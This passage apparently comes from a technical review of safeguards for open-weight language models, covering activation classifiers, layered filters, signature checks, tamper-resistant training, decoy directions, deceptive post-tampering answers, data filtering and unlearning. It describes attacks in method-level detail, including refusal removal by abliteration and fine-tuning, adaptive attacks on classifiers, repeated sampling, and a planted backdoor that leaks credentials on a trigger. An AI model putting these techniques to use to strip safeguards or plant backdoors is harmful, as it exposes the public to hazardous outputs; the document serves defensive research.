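Liu and colleagues also tested Sentinel against an attacker who knew everything about it. The attack always beat a version that used only one layer, taking an average of 13 steps of automated search. It succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full version. A stricter attack, which also tried to keep the activations close to those of a refused request, always failed. But an attacker can choose the easier attack, so 58% is the better guide to the worst case. Someone attacking the hospital's chatbot could download the same chat model to practise on, but wouldn't have the hospital's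 classifier unless it leaked.

### Harm or familiar wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that these classifiers mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained classifiers on activations from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, mainly from the last layer. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly, so they seem to have treated most unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

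A program that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar prompt collections. If word counts do nearly as well as activations, high accuracy on familiar prompts is weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything beyond wording.

Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A classifier on Llama-3.1-8B that had recognised 99.5% of the original AdvBench requests as harmful got only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites right, flagging the rest as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. Individual words also misled the classifiers, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

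Some details of Liu and colleagues' study fit Wang and colleagues' explanation. Classifiers on Qwen3-4B already worked well at the first layer, and early layers mostly carry information about individual words. The harmful training examples were 1,000 sexual descriptions from a collection based on web images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes in a home. Liu and colleagues matched the two groups in structure to discourage shortcuts, but a classifier could still learn to flag anything that doesn't resemble a home scene. That classifier would do well on the jailbreak collection, which has no harmless prompts to flag by mistake.

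The mixed set of tweets and requests is a harder test. Sentinel's accuracy there was about 84%, but accuracy can be high simply because most of the examples belong to one class. A better measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. Sentinel's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

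Other results are better for Sentinel. It was 97% accurate on a mix of harmless and harmful multi-turn conversations, without any training on conversations. A classifier that flagged everything unfamiliar couldn't have done that. Jiang and Pan also found that a classifier built on Llama-2-7B and trained on plain harmful requests missed less than 1% of them under three unfamiliar jailbreaks. However, their harmless prompts came from very different sources, and their figures don't include false alarms.

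Signs of a harmful request often remain in a model's activations during a jailbreak, but a classifier trained on one collection of requests may not detect them in another. An operator should train the classifier on several kinds of harmful request and on harmless requests that use similar words, then test it on collections not used in training.

These studies also don't show that the signs survive in a stripped model, because none of them tested one. The operator's software does the blocking, so it doesn't depend on the model refusing. But if the classifier was trained on the original model, stripping may have shifted the activations it reads. An operator with both copies can run the same prompts through each and compare the results.

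### Extra work per request

The table estimates the extra work for the hospital with 15 requests a second, assuming that no request is blocked early.

| Defence | Extra model runs per request | Extra runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | None, but the prompt is longer | 0 |
| Guard model on prompts and answers | 2 | 30 |
| Self-examination of the answer | 1 | 15 |
| Vote over five altered prompts | 4 | 60 |
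| Second copy during decoding | 1, possibly only for the first few tokens | Up to 15 |
| MetaDefense | None, but a short check at least every 32 tokens | 0 |
| Classifier on activations | None | 0 |

These runs need different amounts of compute. A guard model usually writes only a short label, while each run in a vote produces an answer. Khatri and colleagues cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. Their own classifier ran in under a millisecond, and Sentinel takes about 50 milliseconds.

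Guard models also take up memory. One with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which roughly doubles the requirement for a hospital running a model of similar size. The same guard model adds only 0.3% to the 5.6 terabytes that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up. The extra memory therefore matters least to operators of the most capable open models.

### Two filters in a row

Even accurate filters can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The input filter catches 90% of the harmful requests, and the output filter catches 80% of the rest. The chat model is stripped and answers everything that reaches it. The number of harmful requests that get through is

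$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 20$$

Each filter also wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests it checks. The input filter blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, and the output filter blocks 9,890 of the rest. Together they stop 980 harmful requests and about 19,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in twenty blocked requests is harmful.

A false alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for some filters. Khatri and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 0.858 and a recall of 0.814 on AEGIS 2.0. If half of the test prompts were harmful, those figures would imply a false alarm rate of about 13%, which would block about 135,000 harmless requests in this example.

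The figure of 20 also assumes that the output filter catches 80% of the harmful requests that the input filter missed. Suppose the operator measured that 80% rate on all kinds of harmful request. Out of 1,000, the output filter would miss 200. If the two filters' mistakes are unrelated, those 200 will include 20 of the 100 that the input filter missed. But if the filters share a weakness, for example because they were trained on the same data, the 200 may include all 100. Then 100 harmful requests get through instead of 20, the same number as with the input filter alone.

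Shared mistakes are an advantage when requests are harmless. If both filters flag the same 9,990 harmless requests, adding the second filter blocks no more of them. An operator therefore needs to test the filters together, because their separate scores can't be used to work out how much their mistakes overlap.

An intact model would act as another filter between the input and output filters. If it refused 90% of the harmful requests that got past the input filter, only 10 would produce harmful answers, and the output filter would miss 2 of them. With these numbers, losing the refusals lets through ten times as many harmful answers, even though both filters work as before.

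Users can also retry. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past both filters, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 40 times has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. To stop this, the operator needs to limit how many times a user can try or notice the repeated attempts in its logs.

### Checking the file before the behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the guidance lists 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, bias, content and human-AI interaction. Organisations can use the list to decide which risks apply to their use of a model and what evidence they need about each.

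Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to check a model's signature before testing it. They argue that testing how a model behaves can't establish what the file is. If a model has no signature, the operator should record its integrity as an open risk.

The order matters because ordinary testing can miss a hidden backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. A tester who didn't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary prompts without noticing anything wrong. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another kind of backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

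Filters for harmful content wouldn't necessarily catch either attack, since a password isn't harmful text. A signature check would catch tampering between the publisher and the operator, but not a backdoor that was already in the publisher's file. Many model files also use Pickle, a format that can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file, and F5 Labs researchers warn that scans by the hosting site don't guarantee safety.

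Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to keep watching after deployment for newly reported vulnerabilities, new ways of misusing the model and changes to the site they downloaded it from. They also recommend layered controls, such as filters and rate limits, which operators can update quickly.

NVIDIA added a set of testing tools, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has also built the list of risks into a public safety index of open and closed models. The index tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Its scores apply to the models as tested, so an operator who has fine-tuned or compressed a copy would need to run the tests again.

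## Training meant to keep refusals in place

The defences a hospital can add don't restrict someone who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. To hinder that person, the publisher has to train the model before release so that its refusals are harder to remove.

### Which changes, and on what budget

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. To measure it, a tester has to choose a set of modifications $A$, a budget $B$ and a safety score $S$, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A model with weights $\theta$ then resists tampering at level $s$ if

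$$S(a(\theta)) \ge s \quad \text{for every } a \in A \text{ with } \text{cost}(a) \le B$$

Here $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after modification $a$.

No open-weight model passes a test of tamper resistance that gives the attacker an unlimited budget, because the attacker could train a new model from scratch. But almost any model passes if the test covers a narrow enough set of modifications. Ordinary refusal training, for example, resisted one of the 4-bit compression methods that Kadadekar tested.

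The attacker's training budget can also reverse a result. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied a defence called Booster to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). After a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and few harmful examples, the defended model scored 0.07 when they had tuned the defence's settings against that attack. After a full-strength attack, it scored at least 0.82. Whether this model counts as tamper-resistant therefore depends on the attack, and a buyer or regulator can learn almost nothing from the label alone.

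A useful definition of tamper resistance must also require that the model stay capable. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out that a publisher could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless. For their own defence, they assume an attacker who has all the weights but only enough compute for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude jailbreaks and attackers with enough compute to repeat a large fraction of the original pretraining.

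### The training objective

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), attacks the model during training and rewards it for staying safe afterwards. In simplified form, it looks for weights that make this sum small:

$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[H(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, U(\theta)$$

$A_{\text{train}}$ is the collection of attacks used in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from it. $H$ measures how harmful the model is after the attack. For refusals, $H$ is high when the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. $U$ is the penalty for lost usefulness, which combines the model's error on harmless text with the distance its activations on that text have moved since training began. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much usefulness the publisher will give up for resistance.

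Training starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests. One round then goes as follows:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure $H$ on the attacked copy and compute which small changes to its weights would lower it.
3. Repeat this for several sampled attacks and average the changes.
4. Add the changes that would lower $U$, apply the total to the original model and discard the copies.

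In the second step, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the simulated attack as a fixed shift, so that $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta$. They compute the gradient of $H$ at the shifted weights and apply it to the original ones. An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects every step of the attack, which takes a great deal of computation.

The simulated attacks can also be much shorter than real ones. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Llama models with TAR for 750 rounds, and each simulated attack lasted only 4 to 16 steps. The defence then has to withstand attacks of hundreds of steps.

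The choice of $H$ mattered a great deal. In a version of TAR meant to block knowledge about weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried rewarding the model for being as wrong as possible about the harmful text after an attack. The attacker's error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back to a low level. They had more success rewarding the attacked model for uncertainty, meaning that it spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The simulated attacker then eventually made little progress at any step. A test that stopped after a few steps might have rated the two versions about equally.

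### Noise, starting points and self-destruction

Representation noising, another method from 2024, trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful material look random. This is meant to leave little useful structure for an attacker's fine-tuning to build on.

TAR trains the weights so that harmful fine-tuning starting from them makes little progress. It does not prescribe what form the model's representations should take.

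A self-destructing model lets the harmful training go ahead but makes it damage the model's other abilities. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for an older kind of language model that classifies text and doesn't write it. SEAM, from 2025, applies it to chat models. As Kuo and colleagues explain, SEAM compares two gradients, $g_h$ for the error on harmful answers and $g_b$ for the error on ordinary ones, and trains the model to make this number as low as possible:

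$$c = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

The number ranges from $-1$ to $1$. An attacker who trains on harmful answers moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_h$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, that changes the error on ordinary answers by

$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b = -\eta\, c\, \lVert g_h \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert$$

If $c$ is negative, the error on ordinary answers rises with every step. The attacker gets a model that complies but is worse at everything, including the harmful task.

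Kuo and colleagues tested these defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge before any attack, come from a separate experiment and may be for differently trained copies of the model.

| Defence | What it changes | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary refusal training | – | 76.6% | 68.0 |
| Representation noising | Activations on harmful material | 75.8% | not reported |
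| SEAM | The side effects of harmful training | 73.4% | 63.0 |
| TAR | The starting point for harmful training | 50.4% | 47.4 |

Only TAR made a large difference, and it lowered general-knowledge scores by about 20 points. The comparison may be unfair to SEAM, because a copy that had lost its abilities could still count as answering. Kuo and colleagues don't report whether the attacked copy lost its abilities.

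### What outside tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including some added because they had broken earlier versions of it. They reported that TAR resisted attacks much better than 12 other safeguards did at similar levels of general ability. But they were testing their own method, and small choices in a test can determine whether a safeguard seems to hold.

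*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 study by Qi, Wei and colleagues, made this problem widely known. Kuo and colleagues cite it as evidence that safeguards like TAR are brittle under simple variations of a fine-tuning attack, and Hossain and colleagues cite it for conclusions about tamper resistance that later testers disputed or overturned. An attacker can vary many training settings, such as the size of each step and the order of the examples, so a developer who tests one combination learns little about the others.

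Across the field, Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last for several hundred training steps. Models whose defences survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

TamperBench is an attempt to standardise such tests. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacked models looked dangerous but had lost most of their abilities. One copy of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

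The six kinds of fine-tuning on harmful material did the most damage.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Average harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|
| Harmful examples combined with jailbreak wording | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples, changing all the weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples, training a small set of added weights | 0.81 |
| Harmful behaviour tied to a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in several languages | 0.76 |
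| Harmful examples in a distinctive style | 0.76 |

The jailbreak version was the worst for 14 of the 21 models, though the averages are close enough that a defence would have to withstand all six. Changing the activations of a running model had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The other two kinds, fine-tuning on harmless material by training either all the weights or a small added set, also made the models more harmful.

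Every model reached a harmfulness of more than 0.74 under at least one attack. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had little safety training to lose, rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Of these, the TAR version had the lowest worst-case harmfulness, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

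In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10, and those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

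These experiments mostly used small models. In a shorter test of Llama-3-70B, harmful fine-tuning raised the score to 0.93, so there is no evidence here that size alone helps.

TamperBench covers attacks that train the model or disturb its activations as it runs. Kuo and colleagues found in 2026 that defences built against fine-tuning can also fail against simpler changes that involve no training. Several defences published the same year try to counter those changes.

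### Putting refusal removal into the training

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which uses the same kind of objective as TAR but simulates a different attack. In each round, the software removes refusals from a copy of the model by editing its weights, choosing the layer where the edit does the most damage. It then adjusts the original so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers.

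On the small model Gemma-3-1B, ART cut the share of harmful requests the model answered after abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to a SEAM-trained copy lowered the share from 80% to 64%, and adding it to a TAR-trained copy lowered it from 76% to 55%. ART alone also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0% to 11%.

On Gemma-3-1B, ART also reduced the success rate of forcing an answer to begin with compliant words from 20% to 5%, although it wasn't trained on that attack. In a test on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, ART reduced the share of harmful requests answered after abliteration from 99% to 65%, but it gave no protection against fine-tuning, after which the model answered 77% with or without ART. Combining TAR with ART did better across the two attacks, with the model answering 43% after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration. An attacker would pick abliteration,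 so 67% is the better measure of the combined defence.

Kuo and colleagues do not describe any attack designed to get around ART. The abliteration in their tests closely resembles the abliteration used in training, so these results are an optimistic estimate of how well ART would hold up against an attacker who had read the paper.

### Decoy directions

Abliteration requires an estimate of the refusal direction, which an attacker gets by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, try to make that estimate inaccurate. They edit a few units of the network that contribute little to its output, so that harmful requests also produce a strong signal in an unrelated direction.

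Let $\hat r$ be the true refusal direction and $\hat u$ the decoy, both of length one and at right angles. If harmful requests raise the refusal signal by $\rho$ and the decoy signal by $D$, the attacker's estimate points along $\rho\, \hat r + D\, \hat u$. Its overlap with the refusal direction is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + D^2}}$$

Without a decoy, the overlap is 1. If the decoy is ten times as strong as the refusal signal, the overlap is about 0.1, and an edit based on the estimate mostly targets the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general version of this bound. The proof covers an attacker who makes a single estimate, and the protection weakens if the attacker measures again after each edit.

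The decoy takes about two minutes to train on one graphics processor and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of standard abliteration from 85% to 1.8%. The model's MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and it complied with slightly fewer harmless requests that sound alarming. With the decoy, abliteration also succeeded less than 10% of the time in five other model families.

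Muhamed and colleagues tested attackers who know about the defence. One kind of attacker re-estimated the refusal direction up to eight times and removed the direction it found each time. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the attack's success rate to 65% against a version of the defence built for repeated attacks. The rate was 58% against the best of the older defences they compared, all of which require further training of the model. The attacked model also got worse at conversation, with a rating of about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the original model before any attack.

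They also tried an automated public tool that edits weights and needs no expertise, and its success rate fell from 89% to 18%. RepBend, one of the older defences, limited it to 1.3%, perhaps because training spreads the refusals over more of the network than a small edit can change.

None of these attackers fine-tuned the model or had a copy from before the edit. The lack of a copy is a serious restriction, because Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could add decoys to models other people upload, and an attacker can ignore the defended version if the undefended weights are already public.

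### Wrong answers after tampering

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. The defended model refuses harmful requests as usual. After abliteration, it gives fluent, confident instructions, many with an error in a critical detail. Even an attacker who knows about the defence may be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

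This training also simulates an attack. The model learns to give the false answers during simulated abliteration, and to keep its original refusals and its normal behaviour on harmless requests when intact. To check that this ties the false answers to the attack, Russinovich first trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase. A model trained under simulated attack produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses when intact and 99.98% after a real attack. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the figures were 78% and 0.14%.

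Russinovich then applied the full method to eight models and asked them about chemical and biological hazards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged their answers, looking for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make the procedure fail.

| Model | Attacked answers with a fatal flaw, undefended | Attacked answers with a fatal flaw, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
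| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |

Every model except Qwen3.5-9B met the 40% target that Russinovich had set in advance. Results on prompts not used to choose the final versions were within about 10 points of these.

In many of the tests, the attackers knew the defence. Five other ways of removing the refusals from Qwen3-14B left fatal flaws in at least 91% of its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, without checking whether the answers were correct, left fatal flaws in 53% to 65%. Russinovich also looked for a "decoy direction" whose removal would bring back honest answers, and found none that worked.

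Repeated sampling, in which an attacker collects 64 answers to the same question and keeps the most common version of each detail, was more effective. It produced a fully correct procedure for 2 of 24 prompts on the defended Qwen3-14B and for 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B's 51% rate of flawed answers therefore offers little protection against an attacker who samples repeatedly. An attacker who could also check every critical detail would get correct procedures from Qwen3-14B for 42% of the prompts.

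The defence isn't meant to stop an attacker who already has correct information to train on, or one who jailbreaks the intact model. Like the decoy edit, it also fails if a clean copy of the model is public, so a publisher can use it only for a first release. A procedure that fails could still injure someone, for example through a wrong temperature or reagent. Russinovich says safe deployment would need closer control over the false answers than the study achieved.

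### Attackers move last

A publisher must choose a defence before release. The attacker then has the finished weights, the published paper and as many private attempts as they like. Retrying raises the attacker's chance of success, as it does against a filter. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 succeeds is 87%. Hossain and colleagues' search used 40 attempts per attack, which is not many for an automated program. The training objective makes this worse because it lowers the average harm over attacks the publisher thought of, while the attacker needs only one that works.

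Since no safeguard survives unlimited fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues set the more modest aim of making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, which would deter people with little money or skill. But they doubt that today's methods make it onerous enough. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it isn't clear that finding suitable training data is much of an obstacle.

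One person can pay to remove a model's refusals and share the result with everyone. If a defence raised the cost from $200 to $2,000 and a thousand people downloaded the stripped copy, the cost would come to $2 each. Sharing is less useful against a defence that makes the model answer deceptively, because the stripped copy still gives false answers and each user has to check them separately. That advantage lasts until someone with correct information retrains the model and uploads the repaired version.

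Making refusals harder to remove may still delay attackers. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most people who strip models use public tools that require no training, and that a defence that defeats those tools leaves only attackers able to adapt them. The delay could be short, since an adapted attack can be added to the next version of a tool. It would be most valuable for a model much more capable than other open ones, because attackers could otherwise strip a similar model that has only ordinary refusals.

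Tamper-resistant training can also help operators who might weaken a model's safeguards by accident, such as a hospital fine-tuning on medical records. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL did not protect Llama-3-8B against deliberate attacks, but after harmless fine-tuning the model's harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL, compared with 0.35 without it. CRL left the model's MMLU-Pro score about the same.

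The evidence so far suggests that this training delays deliberate misuse only modestly, and TAR shows how much usefulness a publisher may have to give up for that delay. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing the harmful knowledge, because a model that still has it can be made to reveal it.

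## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training teaches a model not to explain how to grow a pathogen, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights, so removing the refusals exposes it. A model that never learned the subject can't explain it even after someone has removed every refusal.

In the safety-gap formula, $D = a \times c$, refusal training lowers compliance, $c$, and stripping the safeguards pushes it back towards 1. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model lowers accuracy, $a$, which stripping hardly changes. A stripped model without the knowledge would comply, but its answers would be guesses.

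### Screening the training text

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant is to remove documents on the subject before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover. They screened documents in up to two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. Software then searched all the training text and passed any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining collection.
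2. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those that it scored as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. A weaker version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it removed 5% of documents instead of 9%.

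O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. They gave the models no chat training, so a wrong answer from a filtered model reflects ignorance rather than refusal.

The researchers also had to make the test harder to game, because always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. In one version, the models rated each possible answer separately, so they couldn't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering worked less well on a multiple-choice version, although the filtered models still showed less of the unwanted knowledge than the unfiltered model.

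Filtering caused no visible loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. But the general-knowledge scores left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with the unwanted material. The results therefore don't show whether a filtered model would still be useful to a hospital's infectious-disease staff.

### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

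O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

The attack was still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of suitable text to be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous documents would be harder to obtain.

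Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments show that an attacker can cheaply undo data filtering when the missing data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chat models learn from words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed virus families then restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80. The sequences come from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't need experts to write them.

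### Adding circuit breaking

Circuit breaking is a method from 2024 that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text after pretraining. It trains a small set of added weights to make a sum like this one small:

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h'_{\text{harmful}},\, h_{\text{harmful}})\big) + \beta\, \lVert h'_{\text{harmless}} - h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

$h$ stands for the original activations, $h'$ for the new ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to protect ordinary behaviour. The first part reaches zero once the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. The second part keeps the activations on harmless text unchanged.

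Combining this with filtering helped against two attacks that the filtered models had resisted less well. One put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, and the other disturbed the model's activations as it ran.

Circuit breaking also helped when the prompt contained the knowledge that filtering had removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. Models with filtering alone answered well, while models that also had circuit breaking did badly. But no combination of these defences resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

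O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the models learned enough about biology from the documents to guess better.

### Unlearning

Filtering requires the publisher to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after the model has been trained. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its activations on unwanted text move towards a random pattern, while its activations on other text stay the same. Another, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.

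Retraining has often restored knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a copy of Llama-3.1-8B treated with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions after a modest amount of retraining. With a newer version of RMU, the gain was 30 points. A copy can seem to resist retraining simply because unlearning has damaged the whole model.

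Retraining on a different subject gives the best evidence that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning an unlearned model on biology also restored its knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. In a similar test, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking.

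One explanation for why retraining can undo unlearning is that unlearning changes the wrong part of the model's internal signals, or activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) separates these into dominant components, which account for most of their variation, and minor ones. Existing methods mostly changed the dominant components, which retraining easily restores. Retraining recovered less after a method that targeted the minor ones. But the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still lists true forgetting, which someone with the weights could not reverse, as an open challenge.

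### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Unlearning may work better if it starts before the model has learned the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of the removed documents for gradient ascent. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

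$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{kept}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{medical}}$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error on each kind of text, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is the strength of the suppression. Medicine served as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion weights. The last column shows how much worse each model became at questions about biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

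| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Increase in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times as long, and this advantage grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of these models' pretraining data. The figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style rather than many facts.

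### Gradient sealing

A publisher may also want to stop a released model from acquiring dangerous knowledge it never had. In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed doing this by making parts of the network hard to train on the forbidden subject (*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*).

Llama and Qwen models contain many small units called gates. Each gate computes a number $u$ from its input and passes it through the function

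$$\phi(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Fine-tuning changes a gate's weights in proportion to the slope of this function, which is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about $-0.05$ at $u = -4$ and about $-0.001$ at $u = -9$. The weights of a gate with a very negative $u$ therefore change very little.

To choose which gates to penalise, Li and colleagues fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and record where $u$ rises most. They then train the original model with a penalty of $\max(0, u - \tau)^2$ on those gates whenever it reads forbidden material, where the threshold $\tau$ is negative, such as $-4$. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and preserves ordinary ones.

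In one set of tests, the forbidden material was facts about 20 invented authors, which couldn't have been in the models' earlier training data. The defender and the attacker had different facts about the same authors. The score, from 0% to 100%, measures how much of the attacker's facts could be extracted from the model.

| Model | After five rounds of attack, undefended | After five rounds, sealed | Highest score while still useful, undefended | Highest score while still useful, sealed |
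|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 12% | 50% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 18% | 54% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26% | 22% | 66% | 59% |
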